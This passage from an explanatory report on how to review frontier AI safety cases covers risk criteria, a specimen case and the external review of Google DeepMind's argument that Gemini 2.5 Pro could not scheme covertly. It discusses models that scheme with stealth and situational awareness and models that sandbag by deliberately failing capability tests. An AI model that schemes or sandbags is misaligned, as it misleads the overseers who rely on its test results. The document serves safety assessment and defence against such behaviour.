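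The ruling on the facts was narrower than that principle. One tug line equipped its boats with radios, so the court had no general custom to override. Hand wrote that where some owners had thought a device necessary, a court could at least say that they were right. The radios were also cheap and fairly reliable. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) read the case as comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. They apply it to AI developers, whose duty of care they would base on standards and reasonable practice.

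Suppose one of the specimen developer's four rivals filters every route to its model, while the other three leave the same gap as the specimen developer. A reviewer who followed Hand would ask how much it would cost to close the gap and how well the rival's filter works, rather than excuse the gap because most companies have it. But Hand was judging a loss that had already happened, so he knew which precaution would have helped. A reviewer working before anything has gone wrong should be slower to treat a rival's extra measure as essential.

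Practice can also go out of date. Britain's Health and Safety Executive lets operators of major chemical sites rely on good practice only if they show that it is up to date and relevant to their operations (*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*). A filter designed for short conversations might be standard across the AI industry and still be a poor safeguard for a model that works alone for hours.

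### Comparison with a system already accepted

Under the second rail principle, the company shows that its new system is at least as safe as an existing one. The annex to Regulation 402/2013 requires the existing system to have proved acceptably safe in use and to still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions to the new system and operate under similar conditions.

Few AI models could serve as a reference system on those terms, because no regulator has approved them and few have a long record of use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. They regard the resulting "no worse than baseline" arguments as weaker than the deductions engineers use when a system is fully specified.

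Small increases can also add up. If a reviewer tolerates a 10% increase in risk with each new model because it is too small to matter, the tenth successor will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. When a company assesses whether a change to a railway is significant, EU law requires it to count all the safety-related changes to that part of the railway since the last full assessment. A reviewer of AI models can do the same by comparing each new model with the last one that passed a full review.

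The total risk also depends on how many models are in service. If a developer keeps five, each with a separate 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the public faces a total risk of about 1 in 4,000 that year, even though no model is riskier than the one before it.

In other circumstances the comparison is too strict. An early model that could barely write working code posed almost no risk of catastrophe, so nearly any capable successor would fail the comparison, however useful and well protected it was. The comparison works best between models of similar ability, where a rise in risk probably means the safeguards have got worse.

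### Risk limits and the duty to go lower

An explicit estimate needs a limit to compare it with, and agreeing on limits is slow even in industries with long accident records. Before the European Commission (2015) added numerical criteria for technical systems on the railway, it had to check that they would at least maintain the existing level of safety, which took much longer than it had expected. In the meantime, the 2013 regulation kept the single criterion from 2009. Under the current criteria, a company need not reduce the risk further if a failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths would happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. For equipment in constant use, that is a chance of about 1 in 114,000 a year.

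British regulators divide risks into three bands, which the risk consultants Burnup and Smith call unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English courts have interpreted that phrase to mean that a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

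HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public, and a lower limit of 1 in 1,000,000. The upper figure is the same number as the specimen developer's limit, but HSE's figure is one person's chance of being killed, whereas the developer's is the chance that a catastrophe happens at all.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people chosen at random from a country of 100 million. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, and each person's added risk is 1 in a billion. That is a thousand times below HSE's lower limit for individual risk, so a reviewer who used that limit would call the danger broadly acceptable. Nearly any AI catastrophe would pass this test unless it killed a large share of the population.

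HSE suggested a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident killing at least 50 people would be an intolerable risk if its chance was more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the specimen developer's limit is ten times too high. HSE meant its limit for single industrial sites, so applying it to AI is a large extrapolation, but the calculation at least compares one catastrophe with another.

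According to HSE's guidance for chemical sites, its policy was not to enforce risk reductions where the risk was purely societal, meaning that many people might die at once but no single person's risk was high. HSE expected companies to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. A reviewer of an AI safety case who cites the British figures should therefore mention that HSE did not always enforce them.

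The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but neither defines the phrase nor sets a general numerical limit on risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has interpreted the phrase mainly through detailed rules. It presumes that a plant that complies with them is safe enough, but it can demand more when it learns of a new danger. In 1986 the NRC also published a goal that the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident, for people living nearby, should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The goal guides the agency's rules, but a plant does not have to meet it to get a licence.

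In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it orders improvements beyond that level. Similarly, in the British system, a company normally can't justify a risk above the upper line by showing that reducing it would be expensive.

A reviewer of an AI safety case could copy this structure by setting a limit on risk that the developer may not exceed, however much money that would save, and then asking whether affordable measures would reduce the risk further. Using only the second test would be dangerous, because a very risky model could pass if nobody had invented a cheap way to make it safer. If the reviewer used only the limit, a developer that met it could ignore cheap improvements.

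### Weighing benefits against risk

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, instead defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The reviewer has to consider how likely the benefits and the catastrophic harms are, and how large each would be.

This has a clear advantage over a fixed limit, because a model that speeds up vaccine research can justify more risk than one that makes cartoons. British regulators also accept that safety has to be balanced in some way against the benefits people would otherwise give up, as *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains. But they also take account of society's sense of fairness. The bill's definition contains no upper limit, so a large enough benefit could justify any chance of catastrophe. The definition also doesn't depend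 on whether a cheap measure would make the model safer.

The comparison also covers benefits more broadly than harms. The bill does not restrict what counts as a benefit, so every hour that a customer saves could count. The only harm it includes is catastrophic risk, which excludes most harm below the threshold for a single incident, as well as falls in share prices. If a model saved office workers $2 billion a year but enabled many small frauds that cost the public $3 billion, it could easily satisfy the definition.

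If Congress passed the bill, an auditor following the IAASB's rules would presume this criterion suitable because the law prescribed it. Its reliability would still be doubtful, because reviewers may value the same benefits differently.

### Three verdicts on the specimen case

Suppose everyone agrees on the facts of the specimen case. The model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is just under 1 in 10,000, so it meets the developer's own limit. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, including a value for the lives lost, and the model's benefits are worth $2 billion a year.

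The expected loss is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, or $100 million a year. The benefits, at $2 billion, are 20 times as large. The risk would have to rise to 0.2%, or 1 in 500, for the expected loss to equal the benefits, so the model passes the test in the FRONTIER Act by a wide margin.

The developer's earlier model, which did similar work, had a risk of 1 in 20,000. The new model's risk is twice as high, so it fails if the criterion is "no worse than before".

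The developer could also spend $5 million a year on extra monitoring that would halve the risk. This would reduce the expected loss by $50 million a year, ten times the cost of the monitoring. Under the British duty, the developer would have to adopt the measure, and its safety case would fail until it did.

| Criterion | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risk | $2 billion of benefits; $100 million of expected loss | Pass |
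| No worse than before | 1 in 10,000; earlier model 1 in 20,000 | Fail |
| As low as reasonably practicable | $5 million measure would avoid $50 million of expected loss | Fail |

The developer also learns from the failure on practicability that it should add the extra monitoring. Doing so lowers the risk to 1 in 20,000, the same as the earlier model's. The case then passes all three tests, provided that no other practicable measure is available.

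The model passes the benefits test only under assumptions that a developer can easily leave unstated, such as the size of the loss. If a catastrophe would cost more than $20 trillion, the expected loss exceeds $2 billion and the model fails. A reviewer who can't estimate the cost of a catastrophe can still work out the cost at which the verdict changes, and then ask whether a worse outcome is plausible. The verdict on practicability is less sensitive to the size of the loss, because the monitoring is worth paying for if a catastrophe would cost more than $100 billion, a tenth of the assumed loss.

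Another assumption concerns what would happen without the release. Suppose customers would otherwise keep using the earlier model, which provides benefits of $1.97 billion a year. The new model then adds only $30 million a year in benefits, but it also adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, or $50 million a year in expected loss, so the release does more harm than good. The bill does not specify which comparison to make.

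Uncertainty about the risk also matters. At the correctness reviewer's average estimate of about 1 in 530, the expected loss would be about $1.9 billion a year, slightly less than the benefits. This reviewer rejected the case under the developer's limit but would narrowly accept it under a benefits test, which in this example allows 20 times as much risk.

### Who may decide how much risk is tolerable

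Choosing among these criteria means deciding how much danger some people may impose on others, and a reviewer has no more authority to decide that than a developer has. Google DeepMind made a similar point about itself in 2025, when it wrote that deciding whether a given harm is severe is "the purview of society", not of the company.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The safety case did not define severe harm. The paper argues that, as long as society has no consensus, the developer has to make clear what scale of harm its case covers. Because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property, the reviewers adopted their own definition.

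Google DeepMind's point about authority is valid, and so is the reviewers' reply. A developer can state that its safety case covers events with more than 100 deaths without claiming the right to decide how many deaths society should accept. That definition makes the developer's claim testable. Someone accountable to the public still needs to decide what probability of such an event is acceptable.

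Britain has some experience of involving the public in that decision. Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector at a long inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, made a recommendation about tolerable risk that led HSE to publish a document on the subject in February 1988. The document compared nuclear risks with others and explained how operators controlled them. HSE rejected the argument that public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not bother anyone. It answered that many people were bothered and that the public ought to have an accurate account. It later extended the approach beyond nuclear power, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still describes tolerability of risk as the heart of its framework for decisions.

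HSE could propose limits because Parliament had given it responsibility for safety, and ministers and courts could correct it. No body has that standing for frontier AI yet. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress choose the formula, but each licensed reviewer would propose its own way of applying it. A standards body founded by the developers could publish a limit sooner, but outsiders would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

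Until a standard is agreed, a reviewer can ask the people who will rely on the report to choose the criteria, or at least accept them in writing. This is easiest when a single body, such as a regulator or a board of trustees, will make the decision. It is harder for a public report, which has no single user, because a reviewer with two weeks can't hold a national consultation. Several review groups could instead publish a shared set of draft criteria, invite comments and use the revised criteria for a year.

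A reviewer who refuses to name a limit still applies one, and readers can't dispute it unless they know what it is. A provisional limit, once named, could well become permanent without anyone having agreed to it, because a convenient number is easy to copy from one report to the next. An expiry date and a plain statement of who chose the limit would help prevent this.

### Fixing the criteria before seeing the results

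In the specimen case, a reviewer who already knows that the risk is 1 in 10,000 can choose the verdict by choosing the criterion. The reviewer may do this without noticing, because the criterion that supports their first impression will seem the most sensible. To prevent it, reviewers can work in this order:

1. Read the mandate and the description of the system, but not the results. Write down a main criterion, the events it covers, and at least two rivals that a serious critic might prefer.
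2. Give reasons for the main criterion. Name the law, practice or regulator that it draws on, and explain why the precedent fits.
3. Date the document and send it to the developer and to the people who will use the report. Record their objections, but do not give the developer a veto.
4. Apply all the criteria to the results, and work out the level of risk at which each verdict changes.
5. If the verdicts differ, show which criterion leads to which verdict, and identify who has the authority to choose.

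A developer that knows the criteria in advance might design its case around them. This does little harm if the criteria describe a level of safety, because the developer would have to make the model safer to meet them. The reviewer can still keep the individual tests secret. Setting criteria before seeing the results is harder when the press has already reported them. The reviewer should then disclose what they have seen and, where possible, take the criteria from an earlier review or an outside body.

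Sometimes a criterion proves unworkable during a review. The IAASB allows an auditor to change the terms of an engagement only with a reasonable justification, and the auditor may not disregard evidence from before the change. A reviewer who changes a criterion should likewise explain why and give the verdict under both versions, so that readers can see whether a model that passes under the new criterion would have failed under the old one.

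Testing the rival criteria also shows how much the choice between them matters. Suppose the specimen developer adopts the $5 million measure, no other affordable measure remains, and the criteria still in play are its own limit, the comparison with the earlier model and the benefits test. The case then passes all three if the risk is no more than 1 in 20,000, and fails all three if it is above about 1 in 500. Between those figures, the verdict depends on the criterion. If the measure halves both ends of the reviewer's range, to 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 200, and the risk is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, the chance that the criteria disagree is about 70%. The reviewer should tell the decision-maker this early, because even with a precise estimate of the risk, somebody would probably still have to choose between the criteria.

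## Testing the argument and the evidence

After fixing the criteria, the reviewer has to find out whether the model meets them, mostly from material that the developer supplies. The order of work matters, because people who read the developer's reasoning first tend to look for danger only where the developer looked. Reviewers can guard against this by taking eight steps in order:

1. Fix the decision that the safety case supports, its exact claim, the system and setting it covers, and how long it should hold.
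2. Map the routes by which the system could cause harm before reading the developer's own list.
3. Set the rigour that the stakes demand.
4. Check each inference between the evidence and the main claim.
5. List the defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would break a step of the argument or make its conclusion false.
6. Weigh the evidence.
7. Build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify the decision.
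8. Record the doubts that remain and who has accepted them.

Most of these steps come from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for writing and examining safety cases. Writers who follow the method make each step of the argument deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. They then search for defeaters and record how they answered each one. This search counters confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes, and someone who did not write the case is well placed to do it.

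### Google DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The company argued that a model used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. A model has situational awareness if it knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. The company then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, citing five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

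*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how outsiders applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. It does not appear to have published a reply.

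The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the authors' wish to believe it was safe. Anyone looking for faults will find some in any document, so readers of such a review need to know which faults could change the decision. The reviewers worked from published documents, and the steps they list include no tests of the model, although Google DeepMind had released its own tests for others to use.

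It is hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Bloomfield, who co-invented the method, also co-wrote the review that judges it favourably, and no second team reviewed the same case in a different way. The six reviewers wrote down their doubts after a first, unstructured reading, and their combined notes already contained many of the points they later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of these points. Expertise may therefore have mattered as much as the method, though the later work turned vague worries into specific objections that Google DeepMind could answer.

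### Fixing what the safety case covers

The reviewers could not establish which decision the safety case supported. Google DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it played some part in the decision to deploy. But in its later safety framework, the company calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, so the case may have been research. The reviewers held it to the standard of a deployment decision. If it was only research, the developer had never promised to fill many of the gaps they found. Reviewers who can talk to the developer should ask which it was at the start.

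The exact claim was also unclear. Google DeepMind claimed in its diagram of the argument that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in its abstract it called the model "almost certainly incapable". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model, states more cautiously that the company's tests provide evidence that the risk of severe harm is low. The claim in the diagram covers every kind of harm from a misaligned model, but most of the argument concerns scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broad wording because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. This wording committed the company to defending far more than its tests could show.

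Severe harm was undefined, so the reviewers drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for security risks to define it. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

A safety case also needs to define which system it covers. Companies rarely use a model alone. They add instructions, memory, tools, monitors and people who approve or stop the model's actions. The reviewers drew a diagram with eleven such parts and concluded that Google DeepMind had mainly tested one of them, the model itself. A model that does badly in a test without memory may do better once it can keep notes from earlier sessions. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people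 use.

Finally, a safety case needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. Google DeepMind extended its case to immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers objected that the company was meanwhile working to improve planning and awareness of context, abilities that make a model more useful but undermine an argument that it lacks them. The developer should therefore also state which test result would make the case lapse before its expiry date.

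In the specimen case, the reviewer might ask the developer to sign a statement specific enough to check phrase by phrase, such as: "Releasing this version to paying customers, with web access and the current filter, adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than 100 people. The claim lapses after six months or at the next round of training."

### Mapping the routes to harm and setting the rigour

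A developer's list of dangers usually shapes its tests, so a danger missing from the list will probably be missing from the evidence. The reviewers brainstormed routes to severe harm as a group, worked out four kinds of route in detail, and compared them with Google DeepMind's three, which all involved a model sabotaging code, research or decisions. They advise each member of a review team to brainstorm alone first, before any discussion and before seeing the developer's list. They could not fully follow this advice themselves because all six had begun by reading the whole safety case.

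The exercise was still useful, because two of the four kinds of route required neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, staff hand over more and more work to a reliable model until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. In the other, an employee gives a model far broader permissions than its task requires, and an ordinary mistake by the model spreads. A model could fail all of Google DeepMind's tests and still cause harm in either way. These routes therefore refute a claim that the model could not cause severe harm at all, though not an argument that concerns only scheming.

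The routes also help determine how much rigour to demand. Carmakers grade a hazard by its severity, how often people will be exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. The reviewers used the same three criteria. The harm was severe by definition, exposure could be very wide, and control was doubtful because scheming is covert. In a car or an aircraft, that combination would trigger the most demanding requirements, including a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent checks, none of which Google DeepMind had published.

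*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineering standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much work each level of risk requires, whereas AI developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. A reviewer can only borrow standards from other industries and say that they have done so. It helps if the reviewer writes down, before reading the evidence, what a good case for this decision would contain. Otherwise they may come to regard whatever the developer supplied as the normal amount of evidence.

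### Checking inferences and listing defeaters

Google DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form:

- Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.
- The model lacks stealth, or it lacks situational awareness.
- Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

The argument is valid, because anyone who accepts the first two statements has to accept the third. But the reviewers objected to the "or", because the guidance they followed discourages it and because they thought a model with only one of the abilities could still do harm. The second reason is a doubt about the first premise, since if severe harm did require both abilities, showing that one was missing would be enough. Reviewers should distinguish faults of layout from faults of substance, because a developer can correct the layout without making anything safer.

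The first premise was open to challenge. Google DeepMind had reasoned that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and gave most weight to two. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a powerful system made a change without exceptional skill at concealment, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

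Only the CrowdStrike incident meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. They put CrowdStrike's cost at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, although the headline of the article they cite gives the estimate as "up to £2.3bn". One good counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen. But both events were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how often someone intending harm would get past ordinary controls. Google DeepMind could have repaired its premise by claiming that oversight makes severe harm unlikely, but it would then have needed evidence of how unlikely.

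The reviewers also read the sources behind each premise. Google DeepMind had cited two works as showing expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also discusses failures that don't require it. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" in support of the claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. Checking citations requires no access to the model, and even a reviewer with only a few days has time to do it.

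Two of the reviewers looked for defeaters by each taking one branch of the argument, going through every claim in it, and then criticising the other's work. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged 10 of the 20 defeaters they published, including that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, and that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. Google DeepMind deserves credit for acknowledging these doubts, but it left them unanswered.

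*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on software that checks safety cases, mentions two types of defeater in Assurance 2.0. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. In the specimen case, a trial in which the model completed the dangerous task would rebut the claim that it can't do so. The model's 260 refusals undercut the support for that claim. A developer can answer an undercutting defeater with better evidence, but after a successful rebuttal it has to change the claim or the system.

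Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers rank defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much effort it would take to resolve. Reviewers with a long list of defeaters can use the same ranking to decide which to raise first.

### Weighing the test results

A test result supports a claim only to the extent that the result would be less likely if the claim were false. The reviewers applied this idea to Google DeepMind's tests in three stages. They asked whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model had really done badly, and whether it would also fail in actual use. They could give one of five ratings, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

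| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rating |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak confirmation |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak confirmation |

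The safety case depends on the second and fourth claims, so the stronger ratings went to the claims that matter less. The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests gave real support. They describe two others as weak evidence for the developer's claim in one appendix and as weak evidence against it in another. Such ratings are expert judgements, and another team could reasonably have chosen different ones.

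The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought the probabilities would be highly subjective and that the tests overlapped. The two who did this work found that it helped them understand the evidence, but they did not find its results useful. A reviewer can still learn a good deal from simple arithmetic if the inputs are clearly labelled as assumptions.

The first calculation puts an upper bound on the model's success rate when every trial fails. In the specimen case, the developer reports no successes in 300 trials. If *p* is the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than 1%, 300 failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. This doesn't mean the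 rate is 95% likely to be below 1%, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the trials.

The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials. The yearly risk also depends on how many attempts people make. If the true rate were 1% per attempt, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

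The calculation also assumes that each trial is a real and separate attempt. Without the 260 refusals, the developer has 40 attempts, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. Similarly, if staff had used 30 different prompts ten times each, and the model always responded the same way to a given prompt, they would have had only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of about 9.5%. The reviewer should ask for the prompts as well as the number of trials.

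The second calculation shows how far a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose a model that is incapable of a task produces a clean test result with probability 0.9, and a capable model does so with probability 0.3, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly. A clean result is then three times as likely if the model is incapable, so a reviewer who thought incapability 50% likely should now think it 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, likely. A reviewer who started at 10% should move to 25%.

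Now suppose that half of all capable models would deliberately underperform, which developers call sandbagging, and always produce a clean result, while the other half would produce one with probability 0.3, as before. A capable model then produces a clean result with probability 0.65, and a reviewer who began with even odds ends up only 58% confident that the model lacks the ability. A reviewer who can't rule out sandbagging should give less weight to every test it could affect and ask what the developer did to detect it.

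A second test adds evidence only if its result could have differed from the first. If each independent test tripled the odds that a model lacked a capability, two would raise a 50% probability to 90%, but a near copy of the first test would leave it at about 75%. The reviewers found that nine of Google DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness examined much the same ability, and that the suite amounted to about three distinct tests. From even odds, eleven independent tests would give odds of about 177,000 to 1, while three would give 27 to 1, or about 96%. The tripling is invented, but it shows how much a developer could overstate its evidence by counting similar tests separately.

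### Building counter-cases

A list of 20 defeaters can leave a decision-maker unsure whether any of them matters. By building a counter-case, the reviewer joins the important ones into an argument with a conclusion of its own. It does not need to show that the model will cause harm, only that the developer has not justified the decision. The reviewers considered several possibilities and developed three:

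- Google DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. The tests are narrow and overlap, and nobody has ruled out sandbagging.
- Google DeepMind has not shown that human oversight would work. It did not specify who checks the model's work or how quickly they can intervene, and models can produce more output than people can read.
- Tests of a product cannot justify a high-stakes deployment alone. The developer also needs to show that it controls changes to the model, protects its testing systems, and has managers with the authority to halt a release.

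The first counter-case contains six arguments, and the reviewers hold that any one of them, if strong, would be enough. In one, about the limits of testing in general, they write that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure rates around one in a billion. By the approximation above, that would take about three billion trials without a failure, so engineers combine tests with other evidence, such as formal analysis and records of past operation. Whether an AI developer needs to meet such a strict figure depends on the criterion in use, and a reviewer who relies on this argument has to defend the choice of criterion.

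Counter-cases need as much checking as safety cases. The reviewers complain that Google DeepMind offered no proof that its model was not sandbagging, but it is doubtful that any developer could have. They acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field and not just one company. An objection that would defeat every existing safety case may be a good argument against deploying such models at all, but it does not help anyone decide whether this model is more dangerous than the last. A reviewer should therefore separate the objections that apply to all developers from those that this developer could have avoided. Google DeepMind could have defined severe harm and specified its oversight without any scientific advance.

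A counter-case to the original specimen case could be short. The developer claims that the model can't do the dangerous task. In 260 trials the model never attempted it, and the results of the other 40 trials are compatible with a success rate of 7%. Customers will also have tools that the model lacked in the tests. So even if every figure in the file is accurate, the developer has not shown that the model is incapable, and its argument for release depends on that claim. The developer can respond to each of these sentences, which makes the counter-case more useful than a general complaint that the evidence is weak.

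A developer and reviewer in regular contact need not go through all eight steps before talking. The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing missing material, such as the description of the system. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for that material first.

### Recording the doubts that remain

After the developer has replied, a defeater should count as open unless the developer has answered it with evidence, narrowed the claim, or changed the system. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater becomes residual only when somebody has shown that the remaining risk is negligible. Google DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable, so the reviewers concluded that nobody could properly accept them.

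A log of the specimen case, after the developer had rewritten it, might look like this:

| Defeater | Developer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused in 260 trials, so they do not show inability | Retrained a copy not to refuse; it sometimes succeeded | Upheld; developer dropped the claim of inability |
| The filter may not cover every route to the model | Extended the filter; reviewer tested each route | Answered |
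| Customers' tools may make the model more capable | None | Open |
| There may be ten times as many capable attackers as assumed | Called this unlikely, without evidence | Open: the risk would be 1 in 1,500 |

The last doubt could reverse the decision, so it is not residual, though the developer might want to call it that. If the risk is ten times the developer's estimate of 1 in 15,000, it is 1 in 1,500, which is well above the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000. The log should also name the person who accepts each residual doubt, because employees are less likely to accept a vague risk with their own name beside it.

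Reviewers should record their own unfinished work too. At the end of their project, the six went back to their first notes and found several points they had not had time to develop. One was that Google DeepMind had treated each ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model may have it in part. Another was that the case covered whether the model could scheme but not how inclined it was to.

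### The dispute over numerical confidence

Many engineers would like to summarise all this in a single figure, such as 95% confidence in the main claim. This confidence is different from the risk itself. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20 predicts sun, listeners can have 95% confidence in the forecast. The specimen developer's risk estimate of 1 in 15,000 is like the forecast, and the reviewer's confidence is the probability that the argument behind the estimate is sound.

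Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such a figure for part of a sample argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To reach 95% confidence in all seven together, they needed 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more components, and some are forecasts that nobody could make with such confidence. Barrett and colleagues warn that the result depends on the structure of the argument, and that independent lines of evidence for the same claim might improve it.

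Graydon and Holloway (2016), both at NASA, doubted that such confidence figures meant much. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve proposed techniques, most of them based on probability networks or mathematical theories of belief. For nine of these, they constructed examples that gave implausible results, usually by slightly changing the inventors' own examples.

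One of these examples is an argument that engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. The technique rates the argument's sufficiency at 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence on one hazard was very poor, and the rating fell only to 0.77, although a single uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident. When they next relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the rating dropped to 0.08, although the system had not changed. In another technique, reducing confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that a system was safe only from 90% to 86%.

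Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. The best they could cite was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey that asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of a technique after they had watched a presentation about it. They wanted researchers to show that different people get similar answers, that harmless changes in layout don't alter the result, and that low confidence is associated with more accidents. Until then, they saw no plausible justification for using these techniques to decide which critical systems to put into service, and they feared that people would trust a precise figure more than they should.

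Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a limited use of numbers. They reply that words can mislead too, as when American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They concede that before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger while engineers had serious doubts about its seals. Their solution is for reviewers to check the logic and resolve the defeaters first, then calculate confidence only if the case survives. In the example with 21 hazards, reviewers would have stopped at the bad evidence, before calculating anything.

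They also no longer recommend multiplying together the confidence levels of all components as a general method, because the result is always very low and barely reflects how the argument works. Their new method distinguishes between components that address separate concerns and those that support the same claim in different ways. In the example about finding all the hazards, 85% confidence in the search for hazards gives 76.5% confidence in safety, and 99.9% gives 89.9%, which is more sensible than a figure that hardly changes.

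Their reply addresses the counter-examples better than the demand for proof. Checking the logic first stops an average from hiding a fatal flaw, but the reviewer then has to decide whether each claim is true enough to go on, and that judgement is as subjective as the numbers. Stand-up to the known counter-examples also doesn't show that ordinary reviewers would get accurate figures from the method. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that practitioners in several studies showed little enthusiasm for numerical methods, and say only that they hope to allay those doubts.

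Barrett and colleagues suggest making the inputs more consistent by having language models play the experts who estimate each probability. Other people could then repeat the exercise and see the reasoning. But Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything.

Numbers are more useful for finding out which doubts matter than as a pass mark. One formula that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combines the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

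Overall risk = *P* × (risk if right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if wrong)

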